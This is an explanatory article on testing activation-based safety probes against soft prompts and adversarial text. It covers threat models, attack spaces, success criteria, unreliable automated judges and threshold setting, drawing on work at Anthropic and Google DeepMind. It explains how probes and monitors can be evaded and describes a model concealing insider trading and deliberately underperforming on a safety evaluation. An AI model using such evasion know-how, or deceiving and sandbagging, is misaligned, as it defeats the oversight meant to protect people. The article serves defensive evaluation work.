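# Attack spaces and threat models for testing safety probes against soft prompts and adversarial text

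## Safety probes and the inputs that reach them

A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and flags signs of something the operator wants to catch, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or an answer meant to deceive. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to find out what information each layer of a network carries. AI companies have since used probes to monitor their chatbots' traffic live, so probes now face people who want them to fail. A researcher testing a probe against these attackers has to decide which inputs they may use, and the result depends heavily on that decision.

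### From message to alarm

When a user asks a chatbot to check a login page for security holes, a program called the tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. The table has one row per token, often a hundred thousand or more, and each row contains thousands of numbers.

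The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position and mixes in information from earlier tokens. By the middle of the stack, the vector at the word "holes" can reflect that the message is about software security. An activation, written $h$ below, is the vector that a model computes for a token at a given layer.

A linear probe turns one activation into one score:

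$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights as long as $h$, and $b$ is a single number. The product $w \cdot h$ measures how far the activation lies along one direction, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps the logit, $w \cdot h + b$, to a score $s$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ on activations from labelled examples until harmful examples score high and harmless ones score low. In use, the system raises an alarm when $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. A logit of 2 gives a score of about 0.88, which raises the alarm at $\tau = 0.5$ but not at $\tau = 0.9$.

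Probe designers differ on which layers to read. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) takes activations from halfway up the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) joins the activations of all layers into one vector and reports that probes on fewer layers did worse.

A probe scores each token in a message, and these scores must be combined into one. The simplest way is to average the logits, but this can hide a few suspicious tokens in a long message. For example, if ten tokens in a 1,000-token message have a logit of 4 and the other 990 have a logit of −2, the average is −1.94, which gives a score of about 0.13. Taking the maximum logit instead gives a score of 0.98, but then one odd token in a long harmless document is enough to cause a false alarm.

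Both failures occur in practice. On Google DeepMind's cybersecurity data, a linear probe that averaged across tokens missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, but raised false alarms on only 0.5% of harmless long prompts. A probe that took the maximum of a moving average missed under 2% of the attacks but raised false alarms on 13.6% of the harmless prompts. Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI also found, in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, that averaging activations did much worse than reading only the last token. Most current designs fall somewhere in between. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on averages over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that only a run of suspicious tokens counts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes the highest of many weighted averages, each over a window of ten tokens.

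### Thresholds and error rates

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases on which the probe raises an alarm. The false negative rate is the share of harmful or deceptive cases it misses. Raising the threshold $\tau$ lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate, so the right setting depends on how much the operator minds each kind of error.

Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold that minimised a weighted average of errors on validation data, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic had weight 50, a missed attack weight 5, and a false alarm on a harmless prompt that resembles an attack weight 2. Attacks make up a tiny part of real traffic, so a probe that is even slightly too sensitive disrupts many ordinary users. Operators can also choose to block more harmless requests in exchange for missing fewer harmful ones. Anthropic described doing this for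 its Claude Fable 5 model in a 2026 post on cyber safeguards. It widened what it calls a safety margin, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

Researchers who want to compare probes without fixing a threshold usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of harmful cases caught against the false positive rate as the threshold $\tau$ varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly drawn harmful case scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A deployed probe, however, uses a single threshold, usually set for a very low false positive rate, where two probes with the same AUROC can behave quite differently. As *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out, an AUROC of 0.998 also does not necessarily mean that a monitor identifies malicious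 content. The score may follow some shortcut feature that happens to accompany malicious content in the test data.

### Why companies use probes

Probes are attractive mainly because they add little computation. They use activations that the monitored model already computes in order to answer, whereas having a second, similarly capable language model read the traffic can double the computation required. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against some 8 billion for a small separate language model, a factor of roughly 20,000. In earlier work from 2025, Anthropic reported that linear probes performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

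Probes also seem to make different mistakes from classifiers that read text. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get a model past its safeguards) and found that a probe agreed less with a text classifier than two text classifiers agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's score with the text classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone. However, a probe may need a substantial set of labelled examples before its output is meaningful, as Tillman and Mossing note, whereas one can ask a language model directly whether a passage contains a threat.

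In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues described Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini, which are meant to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to identify because a criminal looking for a flaw in some code and a programmer who wants to fix it may send nearly the same request. The team trained the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations for about 3,200 labelled prompts and compared them with Gemini models that read the prompt and classified it.

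The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as language models. The paper is less consistent about their accuracy. According to the caption of its headline chart, the probes outperform language models, but in its main results the selected probe has a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. The paper also describes the accuracy as "comparable", which seems safer.

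Probes and language-model monitors work better together. In the cascade the team tested, the probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and passes the uncertain ones in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, and a cheaper setting still had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

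Google now runs misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. The paper reports that its findings informed that deployment, but this does not establish how closely the live probes match the tested ones. It also reports that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which are designed with the particular defence in mind.

Anthropic's system, which Cunningham and colleagues built to detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, has a similar structure. A linear probe scores every exchange and escalates those above a threshold to a fine-tuned language model. The final score weights the probe's logit at 0.55 and the language model's at 0.45. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which normally means scoring messages without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5%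 of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language post about the same work, calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The figure is therefore not strictly a false positive rate, and it is close to one only because nearly all traffic is harmless.

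The arrangement has since spread to cybersecurity. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a probe that screens all traffic and escalates what it flags to a trained language-model classifier. The verdicts of the probe and the classifier together determine whether the conversation is blocked. In all of these cascades, a message with a low enough probe score never reaches the second model, so the system relies on the probe alone to catch harmful messages that score low.

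In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tried to detect deception by the model itself rather than misuse by a user. They trained one version of the probe on responses under contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and another on responses to short role-playing scenarios. They then tested whether the probes carried over to more realistic situations, in which the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

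They carried over well, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test sets. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chat, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. The authors still consider this performance insufficient as a robust defence against deception, partly because the probe sometimes fires at the topic of deception when nobody intends to deceive. A false positive rate measured on chat unrelated to deception would largely miss that problem.

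False alarms are also a concern when deception is rare. If a service produced a million honest answers and a hundred deceptive ones, a probe with a 1% false positive rate would raise 10,000 false alarms alongside 95 to 99 real ones, so about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

### Who picks the message

An attacker searches for an input that keeps the probe's score low. The insider-trading test involved no such search. The attacker can search through two quite different kinds of input.

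Adversarial text is real text chosen to make a model or classifier fail. The attacker may write a story around a forbidden request, or use a program to try thousands of odd suffixes. Whatever the method, the result must be a sequence of tokens from the vocabulary, so every input vector is a row of the model's embedding table.

A soft prompt is a sequence of freely chosen input vectors that need not match any real tokens. It enters the model after the embedding table lookup, so users can't type one into a chat window. Because the vectors can vary continuously, a tester who knows the weights can compute a small change that would lower the probe's score and repeat the step many times. If the probe fails on a soft prompt, some possible input vectors defeat it, but the tester still has to find out whether any actual text can cause the same failure.

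The choice between the two is part of the threat model, a description of the attacker's goal, permitted inputs, knowledge, feedback and budget. The set of permitted inputs is the attack space. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the weights of the model, the probe or both and can compute gradients, to black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see responses. A test also needs a judge, a person or model that decides whether an input or output has the property the probe should detect. Without a judge, an attack could be counted as a success when it had only turned a harmful request into a harmless one.

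To judge a claim that a probe is robust, readers need to know which inputs it is robust against and who chooses them. Such claims often leave most of this out. Anthropic writes that an attacker can trick Claude's final output but will find it much harder to manipulate the internal representations, which its probes read. Its post gives no separate measurement of this. The evidence for the whole system is that people spent some 1,700 hours submitting about 198,000 jailbreak attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. That is a good record against people writing prompts, but it doesn't settle much about an attacker who has the weights of both the model and the probe, and still less about one who can feed in vectors directly.

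## How the set of permitted inputs is specified

The rules of a robustness test must be set before the attack begins. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) sorts these rules into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attack space $S$ is one of the capabilities.

For example, a threat model for a cybersecurity probe might assume an attacker who wants a chatbot's help breaking into a company's server without the probe flagging the conversation. The set of permitted inputs, $S$, contains every English message of up to 2,000 tokens. The attacker knows that a probe is running but has neither its weights nor the model's. The attacker sees only whether the service answers or blocks each message, and can send 100 messages before the service closes the account.

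Without such a statement, a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could flip bits in the stored weights. An attack must also stay within the stated limits to count as a break. Suppose a defence's designers claim that it withstands changes of up to 1.5 by one measure of distance, and someone defeats it with changes that are small by a different measure. Carlini and colleagues consider this useful research but don't count it as a break, because the designers never claimed that the defence resists that attack.

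### The worst input in S

Let $x$ be a harmful message, $S(x)$ the set of inputs that the attacker may send in its place, and $s(x')$ the probe's score on one of them. The probe's worst-case score on $x$ is

$$s_{\text{worst}}(x) = \min_{x' \in S(x)} s(x')$$

and the probe is robust on $x$ if this score still exceeds the threshold $\tau$. Over a whole test set, the natural measure is the share of harmful messages for which the attacker has at least one way out:

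$$\text{FNR}_S = \Pr_x\left[\, s_{\text{worst}}(x) \le \tau \,\right]$$

If $S(x)$ contains only $x$, this is the ordinary false negative rate. Adding inputs to $S(x)$ can raise the rate but never lower it.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) defined robustness in essentially this way for image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their loss is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and the attacker searches $S$ for the attack that makes it largest. They then trained the classifier to minimize that largest loss. If it gets close to zero, no attack in $S$ can fool the classifier, but the guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside $S$.

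An attacker's knowledge, feedback and budget don't appear in the formula, but they affect how close the attacker gets to the minimum. Testers can also miss the minimum, because they can rarely compute it and instead report the lowest score their search found. Any error makes that score too high, so a weak search makes a probe look better than it is. Random sampling is especially weak. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

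An invented probe with two-dimensional activations shows how much depends on $S$. It has weights $w = (2, -1)$, $b = -1$ and a threshold of 0.5, so it raises the alarm whenever the logit is above zero. An attacker has one harmful message and three rewordings of it:

| Message | Activation | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| First rewording | (1.4, 0.6) | 1.2 | 0.77 |
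| Second rewording | (1.2, 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Third rewording | (1.0, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.67 |

If $S$ consists of these four messages, the worst-case score is 0.67 and the probe is robust.

Now suppose the attacker can move the original activation by a distance of up to $r$ in any direction. Moving it directly opposite to $w$ lowers the logit the most, by $r$ times the length of $w$, which is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. The original activation is $1.5/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.67$ from the boundary where the alarm stops, so any larger $r$ lets the attacker evade the probe. With $r = 1$ the attacker reaches the point (0.61, 0.95), where the logit is −0.74 and the score is 0.32, so the probe that caught every message misses this attack.

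This failure matters more if some real message has an activation near (0.61, 0.95) and still asks for the same help. The choice of radius also needs a justification, because activations have no natural unit. The rewordings moved the activation by at most 0.54. A tester who chose $r = 0.6$ for that reason would have found the probe robust, though its worst-case score would have been only just above the threshold.

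### The precedent in image classification

Research on image classifiers had a standard $S$. A colour image stores three brightness values for each pixel, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. The attacker starts with an ordinary photograph and may change each value by at most 8, which is 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers call this an $\ell_\infty$ bound because it limits the largest single change.

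Each change is hard to see, but together the changes can greatly change a classifier's output. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values. If a linear classifier's weights are all 1 or −1, an attacker who shifts every value by 8/255 in the more harmful direction moves the logit by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. Deep networks aren't linear, but this accumulation is one proposed explanation for why they fail on images that look unchanged to a person.

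The bound removes the need for a judge. A change this small won't turn a cat into a dog, so the original label still holds and a computer can score any number of attacks. The bound also lets researchers compare defences across years. In 2017, the CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies the 8/255 limit with a fixed suite of attacks. Its top model classifies about 74% of images correctly under attack and 94% without one. The two sets of attacks differ, so the results aren't exactly comparable, but defences have clearly improved and the problem is still unsolved.

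Robustness within the bound doesn't carry over to other changes that leave an image's content intact. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, using a model that Mądry's group had trained to recognise handwritten digits. Despite many attempts, nobody had broken that model within its pixel limit. Gilmer's group changed only the background, with no limit on the size of the change, and left the digits legible. The model's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a line at a random angle across the image, which requires no knowledge of the model, and typically needed six tries to cause an error.

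*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed dropping the bound. Brown and colleagues noted that a classifier can resist small changes to every pixel and still fail when someone rotates the image slightly. In their contest, a model has to tell birds from bicycles, and attackers get its full code and weights and may submit any image. An attack succeeds if the model confidently answers "bicycle" for a picture that every human judge agrees is clearly a bird, or vice versa. The model may abstain when unsure, but it must get at least 80% of a set of ordinary images right, so it can't win by abstaining on everything. The first model to go unbroken for 90 days wins the main prize.

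The bound also saves human review, because an altered image can keep its original label. The contest has no original label to rely on, so people have to look at every submitted image, and the organisers therefore capped each team at ten attacks a day.

Researchers now commonly describe the pixel test as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Carlini and colleagues reason that a model that fails it is almost certainly not robust to realistic attackers, but a model that passes may not be robust either. Gilmer and colleagues are more critical, having looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes and found no compelling case. For example, someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, and a pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, since the viewers don't mind.

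They add that many defences against small pixel changes make more errors on ordinary images, so an attacker who just submits ordinary images until one fails would do better against the defended model than against an undefended one. Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors. He thought the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them.

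"Necessary" also rests on the assumption that the real attacker can make the small changes in question. Someone who uploads an image file can make them, but a vandal with spray paint can't set individual pixel values in a car's camera. Carlini and colleagues observe that research on adversarial examples often implicitly assumes the attacker controls the model's input features directly, and they name language modelling as a field where this may be hard. The vectors of a soft prompt are input features in this sense.

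### Language models and the missing bound

Language models have no widely adopted equivalent of the 8/255 perturbation limit used for images. *Position* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that this makes progress hard to measure.

Their explanation starts from what each kind of defence protects. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the image. Replacing a cat with a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack, so researchers needed a rule that kept the correct answer the same, and they used a limit on pixel changes as a rough version of it. A chatbot should never produce certain harmful outputs, whatever the user types, so there is no starting message to stay close to, and any string might work. Researchers therefore almost always leave the permitted set $S$ unbounded, and some also let the attacker fine-tune the model or delete parts of it.

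Defences then become hard to compare. Suppose one team reports that 5% of role-playing prompts get past its defence, and another reports that 10% of machine-generated suffixes get past its own. These figures don't show which defence is stronger, because each covers a different part of the same enormous set of inputs. The image literature had this problem too, but most of its work could be compared. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that some researchers had studied unrestricted attacks on images, while the vast majority kept to the same narrow bounded problem.

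An unbounded $S$ also includes attacks that reveal nothing. If any input that leads to harmful text counts as an attack, so does asking the model to "please repeat" a harmful passage that the user has pasted in, even though the user gains nothing. Rando and colleagues see no agreed standard for which prompts should count as valid or new.

The argument applies only in part to probes. A misuse probe classifies the message itself, so the right answer does depend on the input, as it does for images. This naturally limits $S$ to messages that still ask for the harmful thing. Gilmer and colleagues have a category for such attackers, who may submit anything that carries a certain content. Their main example is the spammer, who can write any email that still delivers the advertisement. But a program can check that no pixel has moved by more than 8, while a limit on meaning requires someone to judge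 each case. A probe for deception by the model is closer to the jailbreak case, since the right answer depends on what the model does with the message.

Rando and colleagues record four opposing views, one of which is that researchers have deliberately moved from toy problems to real attackers, and that the work looks harder only because it is more honest. On this view, researchers could have defined a bounded problem for text, such as a prefix of fixed length or a limited number of edits to a sentence, but chose not to. Rando and colleagues concede much of this, but argue that a field is unlikely to solve large, vague problems if it can't solve small, exact ones.

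The authors also respond to the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a classifier has to give the right answer for every class, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs. They reply that there are many ways to express the same knowledge, and that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They also discuss the hope that some direction in a model's internal representations will reveal bad behaviour before it happens, which is essentially what a linear probe relies on. They point out that similar methods detected adversarial images until newer attacks defeated them. This precedent is close, though it doesn't show that any particular probe will fail.

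Other researchers expect layers of imperfect defences to reduce the risk enough. Rando and colleagues accept that layering has protected users, but object that outsiders cannot rigorously test complicated, partly secret systems. The cascades at Anthropic and Google DeepMind are systems of this sort. Some people also point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues think this may well be true of typical attacks, but see hardly any improvement in the worst case, which the minimum over $S$ describes.

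They end by separating two reasons for doing this research, and ask researchers to state which one applies. Someone who studies real vulnerabilities can work with a vague $S$ and a vague definition of harm, because the aim is to show that a deployed system can fail in a way that matters. Someone who wants scientific understanding should pick a formal problem that others can repeat exactly. For probes, Anthropic's exercise with human jailbreakers is a study of real vulnerabilities. A test that gives every attacker the same messages and the same number of freely chosen vectors to add to them is a well-defined problem, even if no user could carry out the attack.

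According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions to the bounded pixel problem in image research did little against other attacks. Defining a problem exactly is therefore not enough to make it worth solving. It also matters how the chosen $S$ relates to the inputs available to real attackers.

### From natural text to activations

The four messages and the free movement of an activation, in the invented example, lie near opposite ends of a range. Six sets cover most of it, and each contains the one above it:

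| Permitted inputs | What the attacker chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural text | Sentences that read as ordinary language | A polite rewording of the request |
| Any text string | Any characters | The request followed by gibberish |
| Any token sequence | Any vocabulary entry at each position | "log" and "in" as two tokens where typing gives one |
| Mixtures of token embeddings | A weighted average of embedding table rows at each position | 70% "lock" and 30% "key" |
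| Any embeddings | Any vector at each input position | An unrestricted soft prompt |
| Any activations | Any vector at the layer that the probe reads | The point (0.61, 0.95) |

Strings, embeddings and activations are different kinds of object, so one set "contains" another here if it lets an attacker produce every activation that the other does. Containment holds only if the rest of the threat model stays the same, especially the number of positions the attacker controls. For example, an attacker with ten free vectors and an attacker with 200 ordinary tokens can each produce activations that the other cannot.

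If one set of permitted inputs contains another, a probe can't be more robust on the larger set. If it appears more robust there in a test, the search of the larger set was too weak. Gilmer and colleagues call this hardness inversion and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. For example, if gibberish suffixes defeat a probe on 30% of messages and soft prompts of the same length defeat it on only 20%, the soft-prompt search probably got stuck, because it could have chosen the embeddings of those suffixes.

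The difference between text strings and token sequences is easy to overlook because a token sequence looks like text when printed. Vocabularies contain overlapping pieces, such as "log", "in" and "login", so several token sequences can decode to the same word. The tokenizer follows fixed rules and produces only one of them. If those rules turn "login" into a single token, nobody can get the pair "log" and "in" by typing that word. The pair is still a possible input to the model, and it uses two different rows of the embedding table, so the activations differ and the probe's score may differ too.

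Typing can't produce some other sequences either. Chat models use control tokens to mark where a user's turn begins and ends, and a well-built service treats a typed imitation of one as ordinary characters. Many vocabularies also include fragments of the byte sequences that encode characters such as emoji or Chinese script, and these fragments don't form valid text when combined in the wrong order.

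A program that searches over token numbers can end up with any of these sequences. To find out whether real text can produce a sequence, a tester converts it to a string, tokenizes the string again and compares the result with the original tokens. If they differ, only someone who can submit token numbers directly can use the attack.

Up to this point the sets are finite for any fixed length, if huge. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 20 positions, there are $10^{100}$ token sequences. Mixtures make the choice continuous. At each position the attacker picks weights $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ that are at least zero and add up to 1, and the model receives

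$$e = \sum_i p_i\, e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. Putting all the weight on one token gives back that token, so every token sequence is also a mixture. A mixture always lies between real embeddings, however, and can't be longer than the longest of them. Allowing any embeddings removes that restriction, and the attacker can then use vectors far from anything in the table.

An attacker who chooses embeddings can only change activations through the model's layers, so some activations may be unreachable. An attacker who sets the activations directly is not limited by the layers below the probe. A threat model that allows this must limit how far the attacker can move the activations from their original values. Otherwise the attacker can defeat any linear probe with non-zero weights $w$ by moving the activations far enough against $w$ to make the logit arbitrarily low.

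## When an attack counts as a success

An attacker who finds a permitted input with a low probe score hasn't necessarily beaten the probe. The input may no longer ask for anything harmful, in which case the low score is correct. Or it may still ask, but the model refuses or gives a worthless answer. For a misuse probe, an attack with input $x'$ and response $y$ fully succeeds only if three conditions hold together:

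$$\text{success} = [\,s(x') \le \tau\,] \;\wedge\; [\,x' \text{ is still harmful}\,] \;\wedge\; [\,y \text{ gives useful help}\,]$$

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts and 300 score below the threshold. A judge finds that 120 of the 300 still ask for something harmful, and that the model gives useful help in 40 of those 120. The success rate is 30%, 12% or 4%, depending on how many of these conditions an attack must meet.

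The 12% measures the probe alone, and the 4% the whole system. In the 80 cases that make up the difference, the probe missed a harmful request, but the model refused or lacked the skill to help. A more compliant or more capable model behind the same probe could cause real harm in those cases. The 30% has little use because the probe was right in 180 of those 300 cases.

The false negative rate differs from all of these figures because its denominator includes only harmful cases. If 600 of the 1,000 attempts were still harmful, the probe missed 120 of those 600, a false negative rate of 20%.

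### Rewriting that removes the harm

Attackers often rewrite a request to make it look innocent, but the rewriting can also change its meaning. For example, a request for help breaking into a server might become a story in which a character has already broken in. The probe's score falls, but the answer is also less useful to a criminal.

Kramár and colleagues faced this problem when they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful prompts to test their cybersecurity monitors. They count an attack as successful only if the monitor doesn't flag it and an automatic rater finds the model's response harmful enough. The response must be at least as harmful as the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gives to the original prompt, so an attack should fail if the rewriting has removed the harm. By this measure, improving the instructions for the rewriting model raised the success rate of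 single attempts from 20% to 26%.

This check covers the second and third conditions together. It doesn't count a rewritten prompt that is still harmful and that the monitor missed if Gemini refuses to answer it, so the resulting rate is closer to the 4% in the example than to the 12%.

### Soft prompts have no wording to judge

A person can read a rewritten message and decide whether it still asks for an attack on a server, but can't do the same with the vectors of a soft prompt. Even if the harmful request appears beside the vectors as ordinary text, the vectors can change how the model processes that text. The judge therefore has to work from the model's output.

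If the model gives useful help with the harmful request, that is good evidence that the request got through. A harmless response could mean that the model processed the request as harmful and refused, in which case the probe should have fired. It could also mean that the soft-prompt vectors obscured the request, so that the model in effect received a harmless message and the probe was correct not to fire. Counting only harmful outputs leaves out the refusals where the probe should have fired, and so understates how often the probe fails.

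Judging by output can also overstate the failure. A soft prompt could carry out the "please repeat" attack invisibly, by supplying the harmful text itself. A few dozen vectors of several thousand numbers each can hold a lot of information, and a search that rewards one particular answer may store that answer in the vectors. Testers can check for this by combining the same vectors with harmful requests not used in the search, since vectors that merely store one answer won't help with a different request.

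### Deception probes and changed beliefs

For a deception probe, the label depends on why the model gave its answer, and an altered input can change that reason too. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something, so a model that is simply wrong does not count as deceptive.

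Their clearest example is a system prompt that told Gemini it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and the researchers found it very hard to change its answer without strong evidence or something close to a jailbreak. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed what the model believed about itself, which would make its false answer honest. A tester who labelled the answer a lie would wrongly record a miss if the probe did not flag it.

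The same thing could happen in an attack on the insider-trading test. The model has traded on a private tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, and the attacker has altered the input so that the probe doesn't fire:

| Effect of the altered input | Model's answer | Probe's silence |
|---|---|---|
| The model still knows about the tip and hides it | "No" | A miss |
| The model now takes the tip to be public news | "No" | Correct, because the model is mistaken |
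| The model decides to admit what it did | "Yes" | Correct, because the model is honest |
| The model treats the exchange as fiction | "No" | Disputed |

Even without an attack, it can be unclear whether a model is deceiving or playing a part. Smith and colleagues question whether the insider-trading scenario that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used to test their probe shows real deception. Its prompt gives the model an elaborate persona as a trading bot, and the model may just be playing that part.

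A tester can avoid judging intent by looking for known falsehoods, which are statements that contradict what the model believes. The tester still has to find out what the model believes under the altered input. Asking it in a separate conversation doesn't settle this, because the belief may differ there.

Another option is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before answering. A written plan to mislead the manager is strong evidence of deception, but the lack of one is weaker evidence of honesty. Smith and colleagues warn that relying on the lack of a plan would label all deception missing from the written reasoning as harmless.

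### Problems with automated judges

Testers rarely have time to read thousands of responses, so they usually have a language model judge them. Rando and colleagues object that these judges are less accurate than people, that attacks can fool them, and that they may resemble the defence under test.

Many automated judges count any response that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing harmful. Human judges can also be unreliable, since a non-expert may be unable to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

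*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with the majority view of three people on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, but only 83.5% of those it flagged were harmful. The other three judges were general-purpose language models. Between 81 and 94% of the responses they flagged were harmful, but they caught only 6 to 65% of the harmful ones. These were small open models with an untuned prompt, so larger ones might do much better.

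Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. This corrects for a judge that flags too much but not for one that misses successes. Precision also falls when real successes are rare. Gao's figures imply that the trained classifier flagged about 16% of harmless responses. In the invented example, 40 of the 300 low-scoring attempts truly succeeded. With the same error rates, this judge would flag 39 of those 40 and about 42 of the other 260, or 81 in total. Multiplying by the precision of 0.835 gives about 67, still far more than the true 40. A human-labelled sample from the attack itself would give a better correction than a precision figure measured on other data.

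In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people label models' responses under attack and found that four automated judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample contained only responses that another judge had already flagged, so it left out most of the easy refusals. Judges would look better on all responses, but the result is directly relevant to reported successes, which are the flagged ones.

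In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the rates were corrected for the judge's precision. That attack generates many responses to each request, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless one. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them made the same mistake. The human labels also don't measure whether the model's help was useful, because labellers rated whether the model complied and could mark malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run.

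The choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites jailbreak results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, in which the success rate under a rule-based judge was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, it was 64% against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet.

An attack that fools a probe may also fool the judge, and testers then record a successful attack as a failure. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* that a judge's robustness depends heavily on the underlying model and its prompt template.

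Similarity between the judge and the defence is harder to notice. Rando and colleagues give the extreme case of a defence that runs the judge internally and rejects whatever the judge labels unsafe, which gives it a perfect score by definition. A milder version can arise when the same language model labels a probe's training data and later judges the attacks. The probe and the judge are then likely to share some errors, and harmful attempts that both misclassify as harmless are not counted as successful attacks.

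### Fixing the threshold first

Testers who set the threshold after seeing the attacks can make a probe look almost as good or as bad as they like. With a threshold of 0.5, the two-dimensional probe in the earlier example missed an attack that scored 0.32. A threshold of 0.3 would have caught it but would also have raised more false alarms. Testers should therefore choose the threshold on separate harmless data before the attack starts and report the false positive rate they chose it to meet.

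Showing that a threshold keeps the false positive rate within a budget $\alpha$ takes a lot of harmless data. Suppose testers set the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless cases. The true false positive rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if all $m$ cases fall outside the top $\alpha$ fraction of harmless scores, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* uses this to show that a 5% budget requires at least 59 cases for 95% confidence. By the same formula, a 1% budget requires 299, and a budget of 0.05%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's full system flagged, requires nearly 6,000.

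The cases must be independent, so ten attempts at one task don't count as ten. One of the paper's four settings, web-browsing agents, had only 23 independent harmless cases. That was too few to certify a threshold even for a 10% budget, so the monitor never raised an alarm, which made its false positive rate of zero meaningless.

Even with enough cases, a threshold may not hold on new data. The same paper tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent encounters malicious instructions planted in the results of its tools. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7 to 20%. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The paper had required at least 40 such cases in advance and labels the evidence insufficient, but the result is still poor. The confidence calculation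 also assumes that new harmless inputs resemble the old ones, so it doesn't apply when someone deliberately chooses harmless inputs that set off the probe.

### Attacks that cause false alarms

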